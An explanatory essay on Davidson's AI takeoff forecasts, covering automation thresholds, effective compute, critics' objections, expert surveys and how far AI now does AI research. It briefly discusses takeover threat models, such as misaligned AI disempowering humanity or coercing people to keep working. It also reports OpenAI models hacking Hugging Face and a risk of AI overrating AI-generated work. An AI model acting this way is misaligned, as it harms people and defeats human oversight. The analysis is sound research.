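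In a survey of use, 40% of workers would say they use AI. The survey would count a manager who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as a programmer who hands over half her work. It would also count the clerks as non-users because they never open a chatbot, even though AI has taken over part of their work. If firms automated the rest of the data entry and dismissed all sixteen clerks, the share of remaining workers who use AI would rise from 40% to 48% even though no one had started using it.

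How many people lose their jobs when AI automates tasks depends on how employers respond. In an example with 100 workers, AI takes over half of the data entry, which is 5% of cognitive work by pay but the work of eight clerks. If the firms dismiss the clerks, 8% of workers lose their jobs, but nobody does if the firms retrain them to answer customers. The Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's simulation of AI development, has people move to other work without delay once AI has automated their tasks. Davidson recognises this as a limitation, and a more serious one if AI takes over entire jobs than if it takes over parts of them.

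Tasks are easily confused with jobs. Astral Codex Ten describes the 20% threshold as AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value. In the invented economy, AI can do every task in two jobs, data entry and customer support, which together earn 25% of the pay. A count of jobs would leave out the half of programming that AI can also do. The gap could be much wider if AI could do exactly a fifth of the work in every occupation, because it could then perform 20% of tasks but no whole job.

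### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes two kinds of takeoff. *Capability takeoff* is how quickly AI's abilities improve as they approach and surpass people's, and *impact takeoff* is how quickly AI's effects on the world increase over the same period. The time between his thresholds measures capability takeoff. In the invented economy, the 35% and 20% figures describe capability, and the 5% figure describes impact.

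He thinks impact is probably the more important of the two, and expects its speed to vary by field. For instance, a shortage of equipment might slow AI's contribution to new technology without preventing whoever controls the AI from gaining a huge military advantage.

Some critics think the capability measure directs attention to the wrong part of the process. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that the slowest step comes long after a system has the necessary abilities. The talk builds on "AI as Normal Technology", an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. They think AI could be as transformative as the industrial revolution, but they disagree that this will happen quickly.

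They divide the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products on them, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole organisations and industries restructure. In software engineering, models have improved rapidly, companies have built coding agents, and programmers have moved from casual experiments to more careful methods. Narayanan thinks the restructuring has barely begun even there. He speculates that it might end with firms writing software for their own teams instead of buying it from software companies.

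Narayanan expects this last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work well. They took 40 years to develop a better approach, moving power to wherever they needed it and reorganising the floor around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers. He concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

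Davidson could agree with that conclusion and keep his thresholds, because they measure only what AI could do if organisations chose to use it. AI could reach one of them without anybody losing a job. Narayanan's argument is a good reason not to read the 20% threshold as a forecast that AI will be doing a fifth of cognitive work.

The factory example raises a harder problem for Davidson's use of the word "readily". An owner in the early years of electric power could not have rebuilt his factory properly within a year, because nobody had yet worked out what to build. If AI needs reorganisation of that kind to perform some tasks, those tasks fail Davidson's one-year condition, and AI cannot readily perform them. Slow adaptation would then delay the thresholds as well as the effects that follow.

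The delay would be shorter if AI could take over a person's work without much reorganisation. Narayanan doubts that AI will be such a "drop-in replacement", and points out that electricity was not. But the comparison is weaker near the 100% threshold, because AI that can do all cognitive tasks could do the planning, retraining and management that a reorganisation requires, which a generator could not. People would still have to agree to the new arrangements, and someone would have to build them.

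Three years before the keynote, Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* had allowed for slow deployment. He guesses that capability takeoff will last about three years, but expects the move from actual use in 20% of economic tasks to actual use in more than 95% to take about ten years if AI does what people intend. New technology usually spreads slowly, and he expects workers and organisations that stand to lose from AI to try to block it. He also expects many people to hesitate to let AI make important decisions or run the government, even with strong evidence that it is safe.

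He is not confident in the ten-year figure, partly because very capable AI might remove the delays. It could persuade regulators, honestly and with good arguments, to let it cure diseases, or help organisations adopt it faster. Companies might also keep their best systems for their own research until progress slows, then suddenly release something far beyond human ability. If AI did not share human aims, it could override people's decisions by force. In any of these cases, AI's effects could be modest for years and then become very large almost immediately.

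He gives about a 15% chance that AI will still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when an AI system first becomes able to disempower humanity. That sum corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, which is roughly the position of the firms in the invented economy. He expects that AI would by then be *able* to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%. He says the 15% estimate is especially likely to change.

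The idea that AI will remove obstacles to its own adoption is a conjecture. No earlier technology could argue its case to a regulator, so the history Narayanan cites doesn't rule this out, but Davidson has no precedent to support it either. The idea is also more plausible for some obstacles than for others. Better arguments might shorten an approval process, but they would do less to persuade workers who understand the plan and oppose it because they will lose their jobs.

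Narayanan thinks his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Davidson expects AI research to be among the fields with the shortest delays in adopting AI. It has few regulations and no customers to reassure, and researchers already know which of their tasks they would like to hand over to AI. If he is right, AI companies could take AI from the 20% threshold to the 100% threshold mostly by using it themselves, when the rest of the economy had hardly begun to reorganise. Narayanan takes this possibility seriously but says he is not very worried about it. The first evidence on their disagreement should come from whether research at AI companies speeds up as much as Davidson expects when AI takes over more of the work.

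## Why the thresholds are 20% and 100%

Davidson measures takeoff from 20%, a choice he calls "fairly arbitrary", but he gives reasons for not starting much lower or higher. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as automating driving. By 50%, its effects might already be roughly transformative, so measuring from there could miss much of the change.

Suppose drivers earned 5% of the world's pay for cognitive work. A company that perfected self-driving vehicles would raise AI's share of that work from almost nothing to 5%, but that would be poor evidence that AI could soon draft contracts or design drugs. To reach 20%, developers would need several successes of that size or a system with much broader abilities. Davidson counts a collection of narrow systems in the same way as one general system, so four unrelated products that each automated 5% would reach the threshold,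 though full automation might still be a long way off.

His reasons would support 15% or 30% just as well. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he suggests that AI has a significant economic impact once it adds about $5 trillion a year to world output, which he calculates corresponds to 10%. The exact number matters mainly because a lower starting point makes takeoff longer, so forecasts of takeoff length are comparable only if they start from the same percentage.

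### Ten trillion dollars a year

If workers receive about half of a world output of $100 trillion a year, as in Davidson's quick check on the AI of 2023, a fifth of their share is $10 trillion. AI at the 20% threshold could therefore add roughly that much each year. The same calculation gives a value for other points on the scale:

| Share of tasks | Pay for that work, per year | Significance for Davidson |
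|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 trillion | More than AI could automate in 2023 |
| 5% | $2.5 trillion | Too low a start, since a few successes could be enough |
| 10% | $5 trillion | Equivalent to a "significant" economic impact |
| 20% | $10 trillion | Lower threshold |
| 50% | $25 trillion | Too high a start, since AI may already be transformative |
| 100% | $50 trillion | Upper threshold |

These sums are the pay for work people already do. They become extra output only if the people whose tasks AI takes over do other work of equal value. When AI takes over invoice matching from the accountant's clerk, the firm gets extra output if the clerk answers customers instead, but none if the clerk sits idle.

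Davidson thinks $10 trillion is a little high in one respect, because many jobs include physical effort. If a quarter of all pay were for physical effort, 20% of cognitive work would be worth $7.5 trillion. But he also expects AI to speed up investment and technical progress, and to produce more than the people it replaces because it would be cheaper to run. He doesn't quantify these corrections, so $10 trillion is only a rough estimate.

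The figure assumes that organisations use AI wherever it would be profitable, and it is not a forecast of what AI companies would earn. When machines make a task cheap, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on whatever is still expensive, which economists call a Baumol effect. Davidson expects this to shrink the automated tasks' share of GDP without cancelling the rise in total output, so AI that added $10 trillion a year might earn AI companies far less.

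In 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was less sure than Davidson that AI had not yet reached the 20% threshold. He wrote that a three-year takeoff would worry him less if he were certain that AI could not already do 20% of jobs. Davidson thought that even a system trained with 300 times the effective compute of the best system at the time would fall short. The small size of the AI market somewhat supports Davidson's view, because firms could have gained trillions of dollars a year from AI at the threshold. Sales are weaker evidence soon after a new system appears, because Davidson's definition gives firms up to a year to adapt, and many would not make adapting a priority.

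### Replacing all human cognitive output

At the 100% threshold, AI systems could together replace everything people produce by thinking. This threshold is less arbitrary than the 20% one because AI that can do every task is at 100% whether we measure by pay, hours or the number of tasks. The weight of invoice matching at the accountant's firm, by contrast, depended on which measure we used.

Davidson believes that by this point AI would very likely be able to permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to. This is his judgment, not a result of his model. The model can estimate when AI will produce more cognitive output than ten billion people, but he says it cannot predict when misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's, would kill everyone.

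Several of his other estimates support the belief. Cognitive work includes strategy, persuasion and software development, so AI at this threshold would match professionals at skills that people use to gain and keep power. His simulations typically reach ten billion AGIs, more than one for every person alive, within two years of the first. Each could think faster than a person and would need no sleep, leisure or retirement. He also expects superintelligence less than a year after AGI, mainly because AGI would multiply the research effort on AI software more than tenfold.

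The condition "if it wanted to" matters, though, because AI can do cognitive work without forming plans of its own. Davidson notes that such AI may be much less dangerous. One system might translate documents while others check tax returns or diagnose leaks, without sharing an aim. It is harder to imagine AI working without plans of its own near 100% automation, because some paid work consists of making long-range plans and getting other people to carry them out. But a system could do that work well for an employer without having ambitions of its own.

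AI would also depend on people for physical work. At the 100% threshold there might still be few capable robots, and people might still run the power stations and chip factories that AI needs. To disempower people, AI would have to persuade, pay or threaten enough of them to keep working, or acquire robots to replace them. Davidson's belief therefore assumes that an advantage in thinking would overcome this dependence.

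Davidson thinks that AI able to kill everyone, if misaligned, will probably come before the 100% threshold, and that AI able to provide a clear warning of the danger will probably come after the 20% threshold. People might therefore have much less time to act on a warning than the interval between the thresholds.

Some dangers may have little to do with how much paid work AI can do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, point out that designing something to wipe out humanity is not an economically useful task. Someone would need to do it only once, so the AI's running costs and the number of ordinary jobs it could do would hardly matter. A percentage of paid work is a better guide to risks from AI doing ordinary tasks in enormous quantities.

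### Transformative AI between the thresholds

On Davidson's assumptions, transformative AI falls between the two thresholds, closer to the upper one. He started from Cotra's forecast, in which transformative AI means AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. Her median estimate was that training it with 2020 algorithms would take about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. Davidson thought AGI, the 100% threshold, would be harder to build, so he multiplied her figure by ten. His best guess for AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks is 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, so transformative AI would take about a thousand times as much training compute as the 20% threshold and a tenth as much as AGI.

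Karnofsky's condition on half of all wages also falls between the thresholds. If cognitive work earns 80% of the world's wages, AI that can do no physical work would have to perform 62.5% of cognitive tasks to meet this condition (50 ÷ 80). If cognitive work earned all wages, it would have to perform only 50%.

Davidson's guesses are only loosely consistent. If each tenfold increase in training compute let AI perform another 20% of cognitive tasks, AI would perform 40% of tasks at 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, 60% at 10<sup>34</sup> and 80% at 10<sup>35</sup>, where he places transformative AI. Yet he rejected 50% as a starting point because AI might already be having transformative effects by then. Progress need not be so even, and he said only that AI might be having those effects. Still, anyone converting a forecast of transformative AI into a percentage of tasks could defend a wide range of answers.

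The difference between the two targets also affects comparisons of dates. In one of Davidson's central cases, Cotra's method gives 2050 for transformative AI, while his own gives 2044 for AI that could readily automate nearly all cognitive work. His date is six years earlier even though his target is harder, so the two forecasts would differ by more than six years if they were for the same target.

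Two of the earlier hypothetical cases could fall outside the thresholds. AI that does only science might transform the world before AI reaches the 20% threshold, and AI under a ban might not transform it until long after the 100% threshold. Transformative AI falls between the thresholds only if AI's abilities spread across many kinds of work and people use them.

### Whether AI could ever reach 100%

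Some work may stay with people however capable AI becomes. For example, the law might require a human judge to decide benefit appeals even if AI could decide them as well as any judge. Davidson treats regulation as a limit on AI's impact, not its capability. Otherwise, a new law could lower AI's measured capability even if the AI itself hadn't changed. AI can therefore "readily" do the judge's work in this example, even though no court could hand it over within a year.

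Customers' preferences are harder to set aside. A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis may not care who or what makes it, so AI can do that task if its diagnoses are accurate. But another patient may want to hear bad news from a human. If a person's presence is part of what the patient is paying for, better AI can't supply it. If such work accounts for 2% of pay for cognitive work, AI could never automate more than 98%.

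Davidson usually writes the threshold as 100%, but he sometimes defines AGI as AI that can perform "~100%" of cognitive tasks, which leaves room for a small remainder of this kind. If the remainder is confined to a few occupations, such as priests and concert pianists, the rest of the economy could run without human thought. But if almost every job still needs a short check by a person at some stage, those checks could hold up the rest of the work.

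*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This requires better performance than Davidson's definition, which AI only as good as an average professional could meet, but it allows for AI that could never do the last tenth of each job, which Davidson's does not. Assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, the median expert expected that agreement by 2050.

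### Tasks and occupations in surveys

AI researchers still give much later dates for the automation of all occupations than for all tasks, as they did in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The research group AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098.

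The 56-year gap is smaller than the 69 years in the 2023 survey, but the organisers still cannot fully explain it. They think differences in definitions and wording may account for part of it. "Every task" may make respondents think of separate skills, while "every occupation" may make them think of judges, priests and nurses, and of the laws and preferences that might keep people in those jobs. If so, some respondents were predicting when machines would be able to do the work, while others were predicting when society would allow machines to do it.

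AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, in which the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. This is a fair summary of how uncertain the researchers are, but averaging their answers doesn't settle which event they had in mind. The forecast also doesn't give a date for Davidson's 100% threshold, because the survey's "every task" includes physical work, which his threshold leaves out.

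The sample has limits too. Portfolio reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% of the recipients answered. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 responses. They suspect that the sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journal used to compile the invitation list. Researchers' expectations have also changed. The survey's date for "every task" has moved from 2061 in the 2016 edition to 2042, although the question refers to the same broad milestone.

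### The price of full automation

Davidson expects AI to be cheaper than a person at any task it can do. If he is wrong, AI could reach 100% by his definition and still be too expensive for most employers.

Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest that asked about AI that could do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. In their entry, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the cost limit at $25 an hour. They took the question to include physical work, which would require cheap and capable robots, and to mean that people must already have deployed the systems at scale by 2043. On this reading, self-driving vehicles that replaced every driver would not be enough, nor would language models that read and wrote as well as people.

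| Definition | Work AI must be able to do | Cost limit | Must already be in wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 100% threshold | About all cognitive tasks | None, though he expects AI to be cheaper | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times human cost | No, but it must be on sale |
| AI Impacts survey, "every task" | All tasks, including physical ones | Cheaper than people | No |
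| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones | $25 an hour | Yes |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of meeting their definition by 2043. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. They gave a 60% chance that researchers would invent the necessary algorithms, 40% that AI would learn faster than people do, 16% that it would cost less than $25 an hour, 60% that the necessary robots would be available, and 46% that there would be enough chips and electricity. The other five, between 70% and 95%, are the chances of avoiding delays from regulation, AI's advice to slow down, war, pandemics and economic depression. They acknowledge that a product of ten probabilities is almost certain to be small, but argue that every step on their list is necessary.

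Davidson's threshold doesn't require robots or widespread use, so it should be easier to reach. Yet "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives its first three steps a combined probability of only 3.8%. Without the step on cost, that rises to 24%, within the range of 10% to 45% that the contest's judges had given for AGI by 2043. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the price of computation rather than how strictly to read "nearly all".

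Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the human brain's computation at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times the figure Davidson used. At the chip prices in his calculation, matching a brain would cost at least $1 million an hour instead of $10. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect hardware to become no more than about 100 times as efficient within 15 years, so it would still cost at least $10,000 an hour. Their 16% comes from the chance that AI will need far less computation than a brain does.

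## Forecasting the time from 20% to 100%

How long AI takes to get from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks depends on how much harder the second target is, and on how quickly developers improve AI along the way. Davidson treats these as a distance and a speed. He measures both in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system, adjusted for the quality of its algorithms. If the algorithms of 2025 got ten times as much out of each FLOP as those of 2020, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025 would count as 10<sup>27</sup>. For the largest training run at any given time,

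effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means how efficient training algorithms are compared with those of 2020, and FLOP per dollar is how much computation a dollar buys. Suppose the algorithms become twice as efficient, a dollar buys three times as much computation, and a company spends ten times as much money. Effective compute then rises sixtyfold, or by about 1.8 orders of magnitude.

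The formula leaves out training data. It also assumes that better algorithms simply reduce the computation a system needs, so developers can reach AGI by improving and enlarging existing kinds of system.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. He calls this difference the effective FLOP gap, and thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is plausible. Nobody had built either system when he wrote, so his evidence was indirect.

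Existing AI gives an upper limit on the gap in effective FLOP between automating 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. Davidson thought that 10<sup>27</sup> effective FLOP would be too little for 20%, so if AGI takes 10<sup>36</sup>, the gap must be smaller than nine orders of magnitude.

One forecaster who tried both GPT-2 and GPT-3 guessed that two more 300-fold increases in computation, or about five orders of magnitude, might take AI from 20% to 100%. Benchmark results suggest a similar gap. Language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less training computation than others, and the gap for paid work may be wider because paid work is more varied.

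Extrapolating from differences in human brain size gives a much smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger tend to have IQs about five points higher. If that relationship continued, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which Davidson considers enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. He calls this extrapolation heroic. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, although AI may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

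That unevenness is the main reason to expect a wide gap. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* suggests that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, with methods that brought them nowhere near automating the rest. AI might likewise automate a fifth of today's tasks without coming close to automating the others. Training could widen the gap further. If a system can learn easy tasks from examples that each require ten seconds of thought, but needs examples that each require a month for hard ones, learning the hard tasks could take about five orders of magnitude more computation.

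Four is therefore a compromise between conflicting kinds of evidence. The comparison with GPT models seems more relevant than the one with brains because it concerns AI, but it relies on one person's impression of how much better GPT-3 was.

### Crossing the gap without AI's help

Davidson first estimated how long it would take to go from 20% to 100% automation if nobody used AI to develop better AI. Companies could begin by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run. He expected this share to grow about threefold a year until it reached a ceiling, and this growth would cover roughly one of the four orders of magnitude.

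The other three would come from slower kinds of growth. He expected total spending on chips to double about every three years, computation per dollar to double at a similar rate at first, and software to double every 2.2 years. Together these would add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so he estimated that the crossing would take about eight years. The Full Takeoff Model, which includes some bottlenecks that this simple calculation omits, gives about 12 years without AI's help.

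These growth rates apply once investors have recognised what AI is worth, a moment Davidson calls "wake up". In the model, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Growth in the labour and equipment devoted to chip research then rises from about 4% a year to about 17%, and growth in software research staff rises from 20% to 25%. Companies also start moving chips into their largest training runs.

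The model has investment change suddenly at exactly 6% for convenience, and he describes its treatment of investment as "hacky". Investors may respond gradually, or may react to a demonstration before AI can do much paid work. If they respond early, part of the surge in spending will happen before AI reaches 20%, leaving less room for a quick increase afterwards.

### AI that speeds up its own development

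The model's main addition is a feedback loop. At each time step, it repeats the same calculation:

1. Multiply software, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Use that figure to find which tasks AI can perform, and check whether there are enough chips to automate them.
3. Give those tasks to AI, including tasks in software and chip research, and move the people who did them to the remaining tasks.
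4. Calculate how much the larger research effort improves software and chips, and how much AI's other work adds to the money available for training.
5. Start the next step with the higher effective compute.

In step 3, people do more of each remaining task because they have fewer tasks to divide their time between. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that research would go about 1.3 times as fast with 20% of its cognitive tasks automated and 1.8 times as fast with 40%. These gains multiply the gains from hiring, so if a company doubles its human research effort and automation doubles the effect of that effort, the total effect is four times as large.

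Several things limit the loop. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and researchers need chips to test their ideas, however many ideas AI gives them. Even with these limits, automation shortened the crossing by a factor of about 2.5 in Davidson's simulations. His results in 2023 were:

| Method | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full Takeoff Model, no help from AI | 12 |
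| Full Takeoff Model, best guesses | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 2.9 |

The last figure comes from running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges Davidson considered plausible. He redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many cases in which AGI was easy to build but the gap was wide, because AI could then already have reached 20%. The median gap fell from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, and the median time fell to about four years. Allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work reduced the median time to about three years.

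A tenth of the simulations took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. The time depends most on how difficult AGI is to build. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>31</sup>, the median time fell to 1.7 years, because an easier final target leaves less room for a gap between the two thresholds. His personal estimate kept a median of three years but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20, to allow for a sudden jump in ability and for practical delays that the model leaves out.

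Some of the inputs now look slow. Davidson made the deliberately cautious assumption that the efficiency of algorithms doubles every two and a half years, or grows about 1.3 times a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect later estimates of 3 to 10 times a year. They also cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Combining that with the lowest estimate for algorithms gives a 12- to 15-fold increase in effective compute each year. At that rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about three and a half years to cross, even if AI's contribution to research never increased.

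This estimate is close to Davidson's median, but it assumes that training compute keeps growing as it has in the past. Data on the training compute of models released since 2024 are scarce, and shortages of power or capital could slow that growth. We also can't infer from a shorter time between 20% and 100% when automation would reach 20%.

### The spacing of the thresholds

The model needs to know how much effective compute AI requires for every share of tasks, including those below 20%. Its code derives them all from the requirement for AGI and the size of the gap. It takes the seventh root of the gap, about 3.7 when the gap is 10,000, and uses this factor as a step. The mark for 50% lies four steps below AGI, and the mark for 20% lies seven steps below. For 10% and 5% it is eight and a half and nine and a half. With AGI at 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, the marks are:

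| Share of tasks AI can perform | Effective FLOP needed | Further increase needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10<sup>30.6</sup> | 270,000 times |
| 10% | 10<sup>31.1</sup> | 72,000 times |
| 20% | 10<sup>32</sup> | 10,000 times |
| 50% | 10<sup>33.7</sup> | 190 times |
| 100% | 10<sup>36</sup> | None |

The distance to 100% is 2.3 orders of magnitude from 50% and 4.9 from 10%. At a constant half an order of magnitude a year, the crossing would take 4.6 years from 50%, 8 from 20% and 9.7 from 10%. In the full model, progress speeds up along the way, so the second half of the tasks takes a smaller share of the time than it would at a constant rate.

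No measurement supports this spacing, and Davidson didn't entirely believe it. He expected the gap between about 1% and 20% to be at least roughly as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, but the code sets the gap from 0% to 20% at two orders of magnitude and the gap from 20% to 100% at four.

### A critic's objections

A critic who examined the code on the Effective Altruism Forum found that, because of the spacing, raising the requirement for the hardest tasks can have the odd effect of lowering the requirement for the easiest. Suppose new evidence persuades a forecaster that the hardest tasks need far more training than he had thought, but he has learned nothing new about easier ones. He raises the effective compute required for AGI from 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>39</sup> and leaves the requirement for 20% at 10<sup>32</sup>. This widens the gap between them from four orders of magnitude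 to seven, which lowers the requirement for the easiest 5% from 10<sup>30.6</sup> to 10<sup>29.5</sup>, about a twelfth as much.

The 6% mark also falls, so investors in the model wake up to AI's potential about two and a half years earlier. But evidence that AI will struggle to run a research programme is not a reason to expect it to master data entry sooner.

According to the critic, Davidson answered that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, they are probably also bunched together below it. That is a reasonable guess without other information about the tasks, but it works less well when the new evidence concerns only the hardest ones. The critic points out that the gap is a separate input because difficulty may vary differently above and below 20%. When the critic rewrote the code so that the lower marks depended only on the 20% mark, the crossing from 20% to 100% in this example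 took 11 years instead of 8.6.

The critic's second objection concerns conclusions that Davidson recommended even to readers who reject his framework. One was that a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner, if AGI is equally hard to build. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* argues that a wide gap means AI useful for research appears long before AGI and has more time to help build it. In the model, shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by about three.

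This follows if only the size of the gap changes. But whatever slows takeoff may also slow research. If organisations struggle to fit AI into complicated work, for instance, AI laboratories may struggle too, and the tasks left to people will delay everything else. When the critic changed the inputs to represent both effects but kept the difficulty of AGI the same, the model gave a slower takeoff and a later AGI.

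Davidson also concluded that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. He found it difficult to get a longer takeoff from the model without assuming that AGI would need at least 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP. The critic describes how takeoff could last longer even if AGI didn't need an extraordinary amount of computation. In this scenario, AI quickly learns the easy tasks, but good training data for the hard ones run out, disappointed investors leave, and AGI takes decades. The model cannot produce this scenario because it has no term for data and its investors never lose interest.

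Davidson replied that many people haven't thought through such scenarios, so they may not have a considered forecast for the model to contradict. The critic answered that these readers are the most likely to adopt the model's assumptions without noticing them, which seems right. The simulations assume that effective compute determines AI's abilities and that investment keeps rising. They aren't independent evidence for either assumption, so the range of 0.8 to 12.5 years leaves out some of the uncertainty. The critic also rejected Davidson's suggestion for handling work that doesn't exist yet, because it changes what the inputs mean.

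### Automation of AI research as a marker

The feedback loop starts with AI research, so tracking that research is a natural alternative to tracking the whole economy. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. They suggest that governments reconsider any plans that assume slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of this research.

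Davidson expected AI research to be automated early, partly because developers have plenty of code to train on and the work rarely involves handling physical objects. He allowed for AI to be doing 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research by the time it could do 20% of those in the wider economy. Research therefore reaches the 20% threshold earlier. In Davidson's simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% was 4.3 years for tasks in software and chip research and 2.9 years for those in the wider economy.

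The two measures could differ by much more than that. In 2023 he estimated that spending on AI software research was about $20 billion a year, equivalent to 0.04% of the world's pay. AI could take over all of this research and barely move towards the 20% threshold, unless it could do similar work elsewhere. But it might reach that threshold much sooner if it used this research to improve the next generation of AI.

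Companies and forecasters have chosen several milestones along this path. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an "automated coder", AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, leaving people to choose research questions and interpret results. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that over half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

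OpenAI also said in its September update on automating research that it had paused some training after its models hacked the startup Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Developers may choose to stop even if their AI could speed up research. Davidson's estimates don't allow for an unusually large effort to slow down.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

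Anthropic publishes a percentage that is easier to follow over time. It rates its research and development on a scale designed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI has no involvement at level 0 and does large parts of a task under close direction at level 3. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works without human involvement.

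By this measure, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above by August, and none was at level 5.

The 26% describes what AI does at one company, so it is not directly comparable with Davidson's 20% threshold, which describes what AI could do across the world economy. A person also still supervises the work that Claude leads, so that work counts as automated, rather than assisted, only if supervision is a separate task.

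The rise since February is also uncertain, because Anthropic produced the figures from its own internal records, such as staff messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model might overrate work like its own, and staff might start recording their work differently once AI agents are doing more of it. Ghaffary writes that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, which could allow them to check the ratings.

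A measure of speed would be more useful than a share of work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. This fits Davidson's estimates of 1.3 times for 20% automation and 1.8 times for 40%. It is only weak support for his model, since "significantly faster" covers a wide range and Anthropic's 26% measures something slightly different from Davidson's percentages.

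Cunningham and colleagues cite a more dramatic figure, Anthropic's finding that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But that doesn't mean research goes eight times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so it goes only about 1.7 times as fast.

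### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own, and says this hasn't happened. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term because people use it in so many ways. They ask instead when AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff, chips or other outside resources.

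AI could automate all research without meeting this condition, if new ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them. It could also meet the condition while people still did some of the work. What matters is the strength of a loop in which better AI adds to research effort, more effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

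return to research × response of research effort to better AI × response of AI to better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks, to measure AI's ability. Past models suggest a value of 6.5 for the last term, which means that AI gains one point on the index when its algorithms become roughly 15% more efficient. Algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so the return to research is set at 1. At that value, a 15% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient, enough for another point. The loop sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by more than 15%.

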